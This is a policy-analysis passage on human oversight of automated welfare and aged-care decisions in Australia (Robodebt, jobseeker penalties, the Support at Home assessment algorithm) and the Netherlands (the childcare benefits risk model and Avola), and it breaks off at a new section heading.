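Many employees recognised the problem but could not stop it. Luke Baker was an authorised review officer, who reconsidered decisions when recipients appealed within the department. Bannister's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees* reports his testimony that debts used to reach him with an explanation from the debt team. Under Robodebt they came without one and seemed "bizarre or magical". Employees who raised concerns were told "over and over" that the system was working as intended.

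Compliance officers reported problems in early 2016, before the automated stage began, but agency leaders dismissed their concerns, according to Moynihan. In January 2017 the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, told staff that nothing had changed in how they assessed income or calculated debts. The Canberra Times reports that a long-serving employee, Ms Taylor, replied that Campbell was being misled. The Australian Public Service Commission later found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct 97 times. Campbell committed 12 of the breaches, including creating a culture that kept people from properly raising problems, according to SBS News' *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*.

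Trained compliance officers could reassess a debt, as the complaints to Glenn show, but front-line staff mostly could not. An inquiry report reproduced by barnoldlaw (2022) describes employees who were unable to override automated processes. Neither group could change the averaging rule.

### Tribunal rulings that changed one debt at a time

A recipient who lost an internal review could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body with the power to set a debt aside. Few people did. The department's 2015 pilot of the new approach covered about 2,600 people and produced 45 appeals, which the department noted was below the normal rate. Internal reviewers had decided eight of those appeals by the time of the pilot report and changed the debt in seven, though most of the changes were slight. Eight cases are very few, but a low appeal rate is still weak evidence of accuracy when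 people cannot tell how the agency calculated their debt.

Tribunal members set debts aside, and a series of cases questioned whether the scheme was lawful, but the department kept averaging income. A tribunal ruling settles only one person's debt. If the agency neither challenges the ruling in a higher court nor applies its reasoning to other cases, it can keep sending the same demand to everyone else. Other recipients were unlikely to learn of the rulings because the tribunal did not routinely publish its first decisions in social security cases.

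It took a Federal Court case to stop the practice. The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaging in November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024), and the court found the scheme unlawful late that year.

### The government's case for automation

Data matching produced about 300,000 mismatches a year, but officers could investigate only about 7% of them. Some of the rest were genuine overpayments. In the 2015 pilot, 69.6% of reviews ended in a debt, with an average value of A$2,546. At those rates, the 280,000 unexamined mismatches would have produced roughly A$500 million in debts a year. The government hoped to save A$4.77 billion in total, including lower staff costs. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that by Christmas 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week.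 Officers had previously investigated about that many cases in a year.

The pilot could not show that the debts were real. Only 40% of the people contacted the department after the first letter, and half of those accepted the tax office's figures. This suggests about 80% of the reviews relied on tax data that nobody had checked against fortnightly earnings. The remaining mismatches were also lower risk than the ones officers had traditionally picked, so a smaller share were likely to be overpayments.

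Glenn, too, was reassured by weak evidence. About 20% of people who received a letter turned out to owe nothing, a similar share to that under the manual process, and he objected to calling this an error rate. He was right that an agency can reasonably ask someone to explain a mismatch. But in the manual process, officers had usually sought payslips or payroll records for the other 80%, while under the new system that 80% included people who had never answered. Debts raised under the new system could therefore be far less reliable even if the share of people who owed nothing stayed the same.

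He also concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. The software applied its rules correctly, but one rule was at fault because it let the department claim money without finding out what someone had earned. The court's finding came more than two years after his report.

The scheme lost money. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) puts the net cost at A$565 million. In a 2020 settlement covering 400,000 people, the government agreed to refund more than A$720 million, drop A$400 million in repayment demands and pay A$112 million in compensation. The claimants reopened the case after the public inquiry uncovered new evidence, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. Adding this to the 2023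 estimate brings the net loss to more than A$1 billion.

In June 2026, a court approved the second settlement, the largest class action settlement in Australian history. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government has also proposed a law to exempt the compensation from tax and income tests. Without the income-test exemption, the compensation could reduce someone's current benefits.

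### The Royal Commission

The public inquiry, a Royal Commission led by former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and linked it to at least three suicides. In her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, Holmes described averaging as "patently unreliable" and counted the tribunal among the bodies that had failed to hinder the scheme. The commission found that the decision to remove human intervention "was a key factor in the harm it did", according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*.

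The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in general. It said that people affected by a decision should have a clear route to review, that departments should state on their websites where they use automation and explain in plain language how it works, and that agencies should make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated systems, including their fairness and ease of use.

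Access to the rules might have helped most, because an expert who read them could have found the income averaging before any recipient appealed. A route to review would have helped less by itself, because Robodebt had several and people who did not understand their debts rarely used them. Neither of the two recommendations on automation requires an official to check a debt before the notice is sent.

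Other recommendations dealt more directly with the failures around the software. The commission wanted more face-to-face help for vulnerable people, a way for front-line staff to give feedback and get a response, and no debt recovery during a dispute unless the law expressly allows it. It also wanted the agency to tell senior officials about tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues, and the tribunal's successor to publish important first decisions.

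The government accepted all the recommendations it counted, at least in principle, but on automation it promised only to consider a legal framework and an auditing body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Later systems for aged care and jobseeker payments still left staff unable to change the result. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper reasons why governments build such systems. One such reason in Robodebt was that managers measured success by gross savings, so a false debt counted in the scheme's favour until someone managed to overturn it.

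## Australian aged care and jobseeker payments: staff who could not change the result

Two later Australian systems kept a person in the process. An official looked at a jobseeker's case before the software cancelled her payment, and trained assessors still interview older people who need help at home. Neither the officials nor the assessors could do much about a result that seemed wrong. Parliament had given officials a choice in jobseeker cases, but the software did not let them make it. The aged care software had an override button, but the rules rarely allowed assessors to use it.

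### A choice missing from the jobseeker software

Many unemployed Australians have to apply for jobs, attend appointments and complete other tasks to keep their benefits. Since 2018, the government has enforced these requirements through the Targeted Compliance Framework, which runs on a largely automated system. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sets the policy, and Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, applies the penalties.

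A jobseeker who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits and two checks on whether her tasks are suitable, she enters a penalty stage. Her first failure in that stage costs her one week's payment, and the second costs her two. The third cancels the payment, so she gets nothing for four weeks and has to reapply. At 2025 rates, a jobseeker with a partner lost about A$1,430 over those four weeks if she had been receiving the full payment.

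Before imposing the third penalty, cancellation, a Services Australia official considers whether the jobseeker had a reasonable excuse. Until April 2022, the law required the official to impose the penalty if there was no such excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so the official also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. It might not be if, for example, someone missed a morning appointment without a good excuse but turned up later the same day.

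The unchanged software still cancelled the payment as soon as the official recorded a failure without a reasonable excuse, so the official could prevent the cancellation only by accepting an excuse. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), officials did not consider the new question either, and the cancellations were unlawful. They affected 964 people before the department paused them in July 2024. After that, the software wrongly cancelled payments to another 45 people under a separate provision, which the department did not pause until September.

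The 964 cancellations were unlawful because nobody had exercised the discretion, though some of those people might still have lost the payment if somebody had. The employment department has been reviewing each decision and working with Services Australia to arrange compensation.

### Why staff and quality checks missed the fault

The department thought it was giving existing practice a better legal basis, so it planned no changes to procedures or software. Its policy team assumed the lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording required. The lawyers did not consider how that wording would affect automatic cancellations.

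Services Australia came closest to catching the problem. In April 2021, its staff saw a draft of the bill, asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, the department repeated that it did not intend to change any processes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no record that Services Australia raised the matter again, and the government introduced the bill a month later.

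Once the law was in force, the quality checks could not find the fault because they were based on the same mistaken belief. The software passed the department's tests because they compared it with business rules that nobody had updated. Services Australia checked whether its officials' decisions had support in law and policy, but assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful. A reviewer could have examined all 964 cases this way and passed every one. Someone would have had to compare the software with the current law to find the error.

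Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising the department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and kept cancelling payments until July. Iain Anderson, the Ombudsman, wrote that the department appeared to have passed the risk to jobseekers instead of carrying it itself. The department did not announce the pause in cancellations at the time, and his office heard about the problem only in November.

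The 2022 law also required the department to issue protections for people who use digital employment services, covering natural justice, transparency and accessibility. The department drafted them but delayed issuing them after the Royal Commission into Robodebt, an inquiry into harm done by automation, because it wanted them to match the government's wider work on automated decisions. It had still not issued them when Anderson reported in August 2025. Anderson pointed out that the department could have issued the protections and revised them later.

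The missing discretion was one of several faults. Two earlier errors had kept 1,165 jobseekers in the penalty stage too long, and the repairs caused another error that led to 99 wrong penalties. The consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the system in 2025 and could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound.

Anderson's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), covered compensation and decisions by employment service providers. In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025), DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it. The government set aside A$44 million to repair the system. The Point reports in *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) that most of this money will pay for staff to consider a jobseeker's circumstances before any cut or cancellation. The extra staff will help only if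 the new software lets them record that a jobseeker has no excuse but should keep her payment.

### What the aged care assessor enters and the algorithms decide

Support at Home, the federal programme that pays for older people's care in their own homes, began on 1 November 2025. To get it, a person must be assessed with the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital form that uses algorithms. The assessor asks about the person's health, daily life and existing help and, where relevant, uses one or more of 11 clinically validated tests, such as those for memory or mobility. Deciding what to ask and how to record the answers takes clinical judgement.

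One algorithm then decides whether she qualifies for ongoing home support and at what level of funding, and another sets her priority in the queue. According to papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law, the funding algorithm has three layers. It rates what she can do, then how well her current help meets her needs, and then adjusts for "compounding factors" that make her situation more complex than that of others with similar ratings.

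A second official, called an assessment delegate, formally approves the services and the funding level. Delegates without a clinical role can approve only entry-level home support, assistive technology and home modifications, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026). Neither official can change the funding level the algorithm produces, even when the delegate has a clinical role.

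### How the override shrank

Assessors had reason to expect that they could override the tool, because in May 2025 their official guide still let them accept or adjust its results (HelloCare, 2025). But the decision to remove the override was already about a year old. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate hearing it came before the 2024–25 budget. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the tool, told HelloCare (2026) that the final system betrayed what the group had intended.

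The department planned to release its revised assessment manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the programme began. Managers prepared notes for phoning the assessment organisations about the change. If the algorithm put someone at level 5 for ongoing home support, the assessor had to accept level 5. The override remained available for a few other recommendations:

| What the assessor wants to change | Can she override the result? |
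|---|---|
| Level of ongoing home support | No |
| Priority for home support | No |
| Short-term restorative, transition or end-of-life care | Yes |
| Residential care | Yes, if she is not also recommending ongoing home support |

The override button stayed in the software, and assessors had to give a reason for using it. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing planned to monitor its use and raise any overrides outside the permitted list with the organisation responsible. A low override rate in this system would therefore mainly show that assessors were following instructions.

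The department argued that the law gave it no choice. Officials must set funding levels by the criteria in the Aged Care Rules, and rule 81-10 prescribes those criteria too closely to allow a different level. Opposition senator Paul Scarr, who sits on the committee that examined the rules, objected that the rule does not mention overrides. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr (2026) said that nothing had suggested to the committee that assessors would lose the power to override. Both points can be true, because the exact criteria had the same effect as a written ban on overrides. Without a written ban, Parliament could easily miss the loss of this power.

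### What the trial data could support

In its notes, the department anticipated that assessors would ask how anyone could know the algorithm was right once their judgement no longer counted. It suggested answering that the algorithm was based on data from more than 22,000 assessments. These came from a three-month pilot that began in April 2023, and the department had hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to review them.

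Taylor Fry's conclusions gave much less support for removing the override. The firm mainly considered whether the data could be used to build a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly setting the funding. It said it would be prudent to run such a system for a period before funding depended on it. It also treated the possibility of keeping a human decision-maker as an important condition of its opinion. The review's scope did not include whether the system was good enough to replace that person, and Taylor Fry did not examine the model at all.

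The review also found that assessors hardly used the cognitive tests in the first half of the pilot, until the department reminded them. A model built on those records could misjudge the needs of people with dementia, although the review did not establish that it does.

The department later pointed to more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. But these assessments do not show whether the level the algorithm chooses meets a person's needs. Experts had used people's assessment answers to estimate the support they would need, and Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* notes that no studies have tested how well the integrated assessments predict the services people use or how they fare. The article adds that errors in the 11 tests compound when the tool combines them. They may, but errors in opposite directions can also cancel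 out, so only a study of real outcomes could show the overall effect.

### Why 59% is not the tool's error rate

An older person who disagrees with her funding level has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. Requests for such reviews rose from 170 in all of 2024–25 to 989 after the new system began in November 2025. Officials had finalised 606 by early June 2026, and Aged Care Guide gives these outcomes:

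| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

These add up to 541, which leaves 65 unexplained. In the 224 cases where reviewers either affirmed or changed the decision, they changed 59%. That may encourage people considering a request, but it does not mean the tool gets 59% of assessments wrong.

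People who ask for a review are more likely to have had a bad result, so the error rate among everyone assessed could be far lower. If assessments have continued at roughly the pace of 2024–25, the 132 changed decisions are well under 1% of the total. That percentage is no better an estimate of the error rate, because it counts everyone who never asked for a review as correctly assessed. Many applicants are frail, and some may not know what level they should have received.

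A changed decision also does not always mean the algorithm was at fault, since the assessor may have entered something incorrectly or the person may have supplied new medical evidence. Conversely, a reviewer who has to apply the same rules may affirm a level that follows the criteria but falls short of what the person needs. Withdrawals are just as hard to interpret, because someone might give up, get a new assessment or die before the review ends. Only a blind reassessment of a random sample could measure the error rate.

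Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Like the earlier evidence of mistakes, these cases can show what goes wrong but not how often. Providers also earn more when their clients receive more funding.

### The Ombudsman's second investigation of an automated system

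Anderson announced an investigation of the tool in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission welcomed it in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), calling human oversight, transparency and review essential. In his report of 26 October, Anderson found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and he agreed that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions. He also concluded that the department had misunderstood important parts of its own rules and perhaps still did, as Orange City Life reported in *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.

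One complaint concerned a woman with a progressive neurological disease. The system assigned her a wait of ten to 11 months despite her considerable needs, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile*. A low priority can do as much harm as a low funding level when a person's condition is getting worse, because they may need more help by the time the money arrives.

EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) notes that the investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often people received the wrong one. Anderson's criticism that a reasonable person would lack confidence in the system is therefore based on its design, law and oversight. He recommended an independent clinical evaluation of the algorithm's accuracy.

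He lacked that confidence because the trials and consultations the department cited had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department had also not enforced the quality controls in its contracts with assessment organisations or checked that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which summarises reporting by The Guardian. These failures matter more when nobody can correct the result, because a mistake by an unqualified assessor goes straight into the funding decision.

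Anderson said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department made it more transparent. But an official had written in an internal email in October 2025 that it was "not a black box model". The official was discussing the Royal Commission's recommendation that independent experts should be able to examine government algorithms, and thought the tool could meet it. The official acknowledged in the same email that the rules did not include the equations for the compounding factors, so people outside the department could not see how the algorithm worked.

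It published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, nearly a year after that email and less than three weeks before Anderson's report. Anderson welcomed the release but said it was still unclear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. He found that the department had not complied with two Robodebt recommendations, one on transparency and routes to review and the other calling for a body to audit automated decisions.

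### Consistency as an argument against overrides

The department defends the system mainly by arguing that standard rules treat people consistently. It says people with similar characteristics and needs should receive the same funding, wherever they live and whoever assesses them. This is an advantage over individual discretion, under which one assessor might give a person level 4 and another level 6, and confident families might be better at arguing for more. The department also says money for aged care is limited, so extra funding for one person can mean a longer wait for someone else.

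The shortage may have other causes that a tighter algorithm would not fix. The government underspent its aged care budget by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, according to figures the MP Rebekha Sharkie gave Parliament, and the minister blamed providers' limited capacity.

Consistent rules produce consistent funding only if assessors record people's needs in the same way. If two assessors score the same person's mobility differently, she can still receive different levels of support. Removing the override may make this worse, because an assessor who expects the result to be too low now has a reason to exaggerate the person's needs. The released papers do not show whether assessors do this, but exaggeration would be harder to detect than an override with a written reason.

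The algorithm also cannot distinguish people in ways that its questions miss. Suppose two people have the same scores today, but one is stable and the other has a disease that will leave her unable to walk within months. If the tool does not capture that difference, it will treat them the same and leave one without enough help. The department already accepts clinical judgement for end-of-life and restorative care. Its case for refusing such judgement in ongoing home support would be stronger with evidence that the algorithm makes fewer serious mistakes than assessors do.

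A limited override could preserve much of the consistency. The department could require a second clinician to approve each change and publish how often each organisation made them. If many assessors overrode the result for the same condition, that would suggest a fault in the algorithm. Even without an override, the department could ask assessors to record the level they would choose before showing them the result.

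### The override bill and the January 2027 review route

In 2026, the opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill to let qualified assessors overturn a result that understated someone's needs or priority. The Greens and the independent senator David Pocock co-sponsored it. The Senate passed it on 2 July, although the governing Labor Party opposed it. A petition titled *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* said in late October that the government was still blocking it.

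Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reported that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, had promised to develop a way for people to intervene in contested decisions. The government announced the new review route on 16 October and expects it to begin in January 2027. Assessors will be able to refer a decision to the department if they think it is wrong, but only in exceptional circumstances.

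A referral leaves the original result in place until someone at the department acts. The person who met the applicant still cannot correct it, and the official who can may have seen only her file. Whether referral helps will depend largely on how the department defines "exceptional", how long it takes and whether its reviewers can depart from rule 81-10. Anderson doubted that referral would be enough. He recommended changing the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases.

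A Senate committee agreed with Anderson in an interim report in November 2026. It recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* says the committee wants the law to allow this at the point of assessment, before an incorrect result can delay someone's care. The government has ordered an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority. It expects to publish the review in the first half of 2027, some months after the new referral route opens.

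## Dutch childcare benefits: staff reviewing flagged files without the reasons

Dutch officials who checked childcare benefit applications could approve an application that software had flagged, but they could not see why the software had flagged it. Australian aged care assessors, by contrast, could see why a result was wrong but could not change it.

The benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study, from 33.3% for high-income families to 96% for low-income families. About 583,000 households received it in 2020. The benefits division of the Dutch tax authority pays in advance and works out the final amount later, so a family may have to repay some of the money even if nobody made a mistake. Over several years, the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

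### How the model chose files

The division began using its "risk classification model" in 2013. The division's director said the model was meant to catch errors while the benefit was still being paid in advance, so that families would not face large repayments later. The most detailed account of how the model worked is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens).

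The division trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. This produced a scorecard that gave points for each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. Every month, the model used the scorecard to give new applications and changes to existing ones a risk score between 0 and 1. The 100 applications with the highest scores went to staff. The division also said that it checked essentially everything above 0.8 by hand, along with the highest-scoring applications below that. Low-scoring applications went through automatically.

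A high score could delay payment, because the software held back the draft decision until an official had looked at it. The official usually asked the parent for documents. If these were satisfactory, the division released the payment along with any arrears.

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. The tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013, and surviving records confirm its use from March 2016 to October 2018. According to the division's director, being foreign raised the score but could not produce a high score on its own. The division dropped the indicator when retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors.

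Foreign parents can receive the benefit if they live in the Netherlands lawfully. The model had no indicator for lawful residence, so it used citizenship instead. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found this unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the division's use of nationality data, as Computable reported. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), a junior minister, told parliament that the government accepted the investigation's conclusions. But that same year the government argued to Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rejected the distinction because citizenship affected applicants' scores.

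### What a reviewer could do with an unexplained flag

The official reviewing a flagged application could not see which indicators had produced the score. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens based this finding on the tax authority's written statement that the employee "does not know why the system selects a case". Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) makes the same point but cites the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens investigation, so it is not separate confirmation. Still, the tax authority had little reason to invent a detail that made it look bad.

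Suppose the model flags an application partly because the childcare centre is 40 kilometres from the family's home. An official who knows this can ask where the parent works, and may learn that the parent's office is next door to the centre. If the official sees only that the file is high-risk, she has to guess what might be wrong. She could check everything, check for the most common problems, or ask the parent for more evidence. If she finds nothing, she can't tell whether the flag was a false alarm or she missed the problem.

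A wide search also turns up faults unrelated to the flag. Suppose 30% of all files contain a small paperwork mistake, such as a missing signature. If the model chose 100 files at random, a thorough official would still find mistakes in about 30 of them. She might conclude that the model was good at finding bad applications, even though it had chosen the files at random. She could discover this only by checking a random sample of unflagged files just as thoroughly.

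The results of these reviews could then affect the model. For example, two groups of 1,000 families might each have 300 files that contain a small mistake. If the model sends staff 80 files from the first group and 20 from the second, they might find 24 mistakes in the first and six in the second. If the division then retrained the model as though every unchecked file were correct, the first group would appear to make four times as many mistakes. Using only checked files would avoid this, because 30% of them contain a mistake in both groups. The later removal of the citizenship indicator shows that retraining could at least sometimes weaken a pattern.

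These examples show how an unexplained flag can mislead a careful official. How often this happened to Dutch officials is unclear, because the data protection authority investigated the use of nationality rather than how staff reached their conclusions.

Officials knew that the model had rated the application among the riskiest that month, so their review wasn't fully independent. They weren't told the reasons for the rating, which kept them from just confirming those reasons but didn't hide that the file had been flagged. For an independent review, the division would have had to mix flagged files with randomly chosen ones and not tell officials which were which.

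Parents had even less information than the staff. According to Amnesty International, the tax authority often gave no answer when parents asked which information was wrong or which document was missing. The model's secrecy can explain only part of this, because even an official who did not know why the software had selected a file should have been able to say which document she still needed.

### How much of the scandal was due to the model

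Amnesty International describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal and does not attribute all the harm to it. A family could lose money at several stages, and the model directly affected only the first:

| Stage | What determined the outcome | What it could mean for the family |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting a file | The model, or staff following up a suspicion | Delayed payment and a request for documents |
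| Calling a parent a fraudster | An official's decision | Repaying some or all of the benefit |
| Deciding how much to reclaim | Strict recovery rules | Repaying everything after a small mistake |
| Refusing instalments | Fixed financial thresholds | Having to repay the whole debt at once |

The recovery rules turned small mistakes into large debts. The tax authority could reclaim the whole benefit and stop future payments if the childcare contract lacked a signature or the parents paid their own contribution late or only in part. For example, a low-income family with childcare costs of €10,000 would receive €9,600 and have to pay the remaining €400. If they paid only €350, they would owe the full €9,600, whereas reclaiming only the benefit on the missing €50 would cost them €48. A high-income family with the same costs and shortfall would owe about €3,330, because it had received a smaller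 benefit.

The tax authority then used another shortcut to decide who could repay in instalments. If it had labelled a parent a fraudster and she had either received more than €10,000 a year or owed more than €3,000, it assumed without checking that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. She then had to repay the whole amount at once. A family with several children in childcare could easily receive more than €10,000 a year honestly. The authority set the €3,000 threshold only to speed up decisions on thousands of requests for payment plans.

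Officials also had a reason to reclaim as much as possible, because the tax authority had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its costs. As with Robodebt's savings targets, a false debt could look like a success. Telling officials why the model had flagged a file would not have removed this pressure.

Parents could go to court, but a judge who accepts that the law requires full repayment has little room to help. The judge can check whether a payment was late, but has no reason to ask whether the family should lose the whole benefit over it. Recoveries could run to tens of thousands of euros. Amnesty International illustrates this with a 2017 case before the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court.

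Staff also discriminated without the model. They searched databases by nationality when they suspected organised fraud. In one case, suspicions about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Some officials referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". Officials who already held such views might not have questioned the use of citizenship even if they had seen the model's indicators.

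The model probably selected only a minority of the families harmed. At 100 applications a month, it would have sent staff about 7,200 in six years, whereas 42,000 parents had come forward as victims by 2021. The 7,200 figure is rough, because staff may have checked more than 100 in months when many applications scored above 0.8. Even a perfect model would have left the recovery rules in place, and a family chosen at random could have faced the same ruinous debt.

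### Victims and compensation in 2026

There is no reliable count of the families harmed. Of the 42,000 parents who had come forward by 2021, 19,000 had already received at least €30,000, the minimum the government promised to those it had wrongly accused. But officials may have accepted many people who were not victims. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), seven sources who had worked closely on the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents, and that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about it.

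The ministry did not expressly deny this. According to Waarmaarraar's repost of the article, it replied that it could not give a well-founded number without reassessing every file. It does not plan to ask for the money back. The safest description is still that the scandal harmed tens of thousands of families.

By September 2026, the government had finished nearly all the individual assessments and was working on claims for additional losses, according to the progress letter in 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Parents can bring these claims through MijnHerstel, a government service, or SGH, a foundation. About 2,300 parents were applying through MijnHerstel, almost 500 had received an offer and only 75 had settled, according to finance ministry figures in Blik op Nieuws' *Vergoeden aanvullende schade gedupeerde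 ouders gaat sneller*.

The government wants to finish financial compensation by the end of 2027. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that SGH was completing about 300 claims a month and needed to complete at least 675. Over 15 months, the current rate would complete 4,500 claims and the required rate about 10,100. The responsible minister, Sandra Palmen, set up a taskforce to speed this up, but members of parliament complained that she had offered no concrete steps, according to ANP's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel*. Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026) reports that the government sent parliament a bill in October that would set clearer steps and deadlines for parents and municipalities.

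### Avola: a recommendation that comes with reasons

Some Dutch municipalities now use software called Avola to help decide who qualifies for social assistance. It applies fixed rules based on the law rather than predicting who might have made a mistake. It also gives officials much more information than the childcare model did. According to *Rights of Rotterdam residents*, an entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, Avola produces a report that recommends a decision, explains how it applied the rules and identifies the decisive data. A caseworker makes the decision and may depart from the recommendation.

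The entry is less helpful about what could go wrong. It claims that only incorrect information can lead to incorrect advice, because the municipality systematically checks the rules and accepts no errors in them. Algorithm Register's *Assess assistance application*, for the Leiden region's system, makes the same claim. This is too confident, since Robodebt's averaging rule turned accurate yearly incomes into false debts. A caseworker who believes that Avola's rules cannot be wrong will check the applicant's data but not whether the rules interpret the law correctly.

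In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) examined how Avola is governed in an unnamed municipality. They interviewed municipal staff, read the municipality's assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights, and held workshops. The eight participants were four municipal employees, two people from an ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations, and none was a caseworker who used Avola.

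This matters most for what the study can establish about pressure on caseworkers. A legal adviser from a civil society organisation pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. The adviser suggested that they may have had little time to disagree and had to write a justification that quality assurance staff would check. This concern from an informed outsider is plausible, but it is not evidence that caseworkers in this municipality felt such pressure.

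The researchers also used a safety engineering method that starts with a harm, maps the people and procedures meant to prevent it, and works out how they could fail. The resulting "loss scenarios" are hypothetical, although some draw on documents and interviews. Their main points have quite different kinds of support:

| Point about Avola | Basis |
|---|---|
| Complaints go to the caseworker responsible for the case | Interview with municipal staff |
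| The municipality did not track error measures | Its impact assessment |
| Time pressure and written justifications may discourage disagreement | Suggestion from a workshop participant |
| A caseworker misses an error caused by outdated records and wrongly refuses benefits | Hypothetical scenario |
| Staff handle complaints one by one and miss a repeated error | Hypothetical scenario |

The most worrying documented finding is the lack of error measures. When asked which measures it used, the municipality wrote that errors did happen but were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Without a count, the municipality cannot know that the errors are marginal. The researchers noted that the developer may have tested the software more rigorously than the assessment suggests. An employee blamed the assessment's lack of detail on insufficient expertise or resources.

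The possible effect of written justifications should be tested properly, because they can also help supervisors spot unfair decisions and faulty rules. The danger comes from requiring them only when a caseworker disagrees, because that makes agreeing easier, as would the manager's approval proposed in Michigan. A municipality could instead require a short reason for every decision and allow enough time to write it. It could then compare the two arrangements to see whether caseworkers catch more errors under the second.

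### What a reviewer needs to see

An official reviewing a risk flag needs to know which indicators raised the score, what values the model used, where those values came from, and whether each indicator is relevant to eligibility. If she can see that foreign citizenship raised the score, she can check that the parent lives in the country lawfully and then disregard the citizenship indicator.

The reviewer should also know how often similar flags turn out to be right. The agency would have to calculate this from careful checks of past cases, and count separately the mistakes that changed a family's entitlement. Otherwise, minor errors such as missing signatures could make a poor model look accurate.

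An official reviewing a recommendation from a system like Avola needs the rule and the law it is based on, including any exceptions, and the date and source of each decisive fact. Suppose Avola recommends refusing an application because a database shows that the applicant has a job. If the report shows that the record is three months old, the caseworker can ask for a recent payslip or a termination letter. She may not think to ask if the report states only that the applicant earns too much.

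In both kinds of system, the official needs the original documents and a way to contact the applicant, who may have the only evidence that the software is wrong. Amnesty International therefore wants agencies to explain the systems' logic to the people affected, even when an official makes the final decision. In the childcare example, the agency could tell the parent that it was questioning the distance to the centre and ask where she worked. She could answer in one letter, without sending every contract and bank statement she had.

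## Poland and Allegheny County: caseworkers who could override the score

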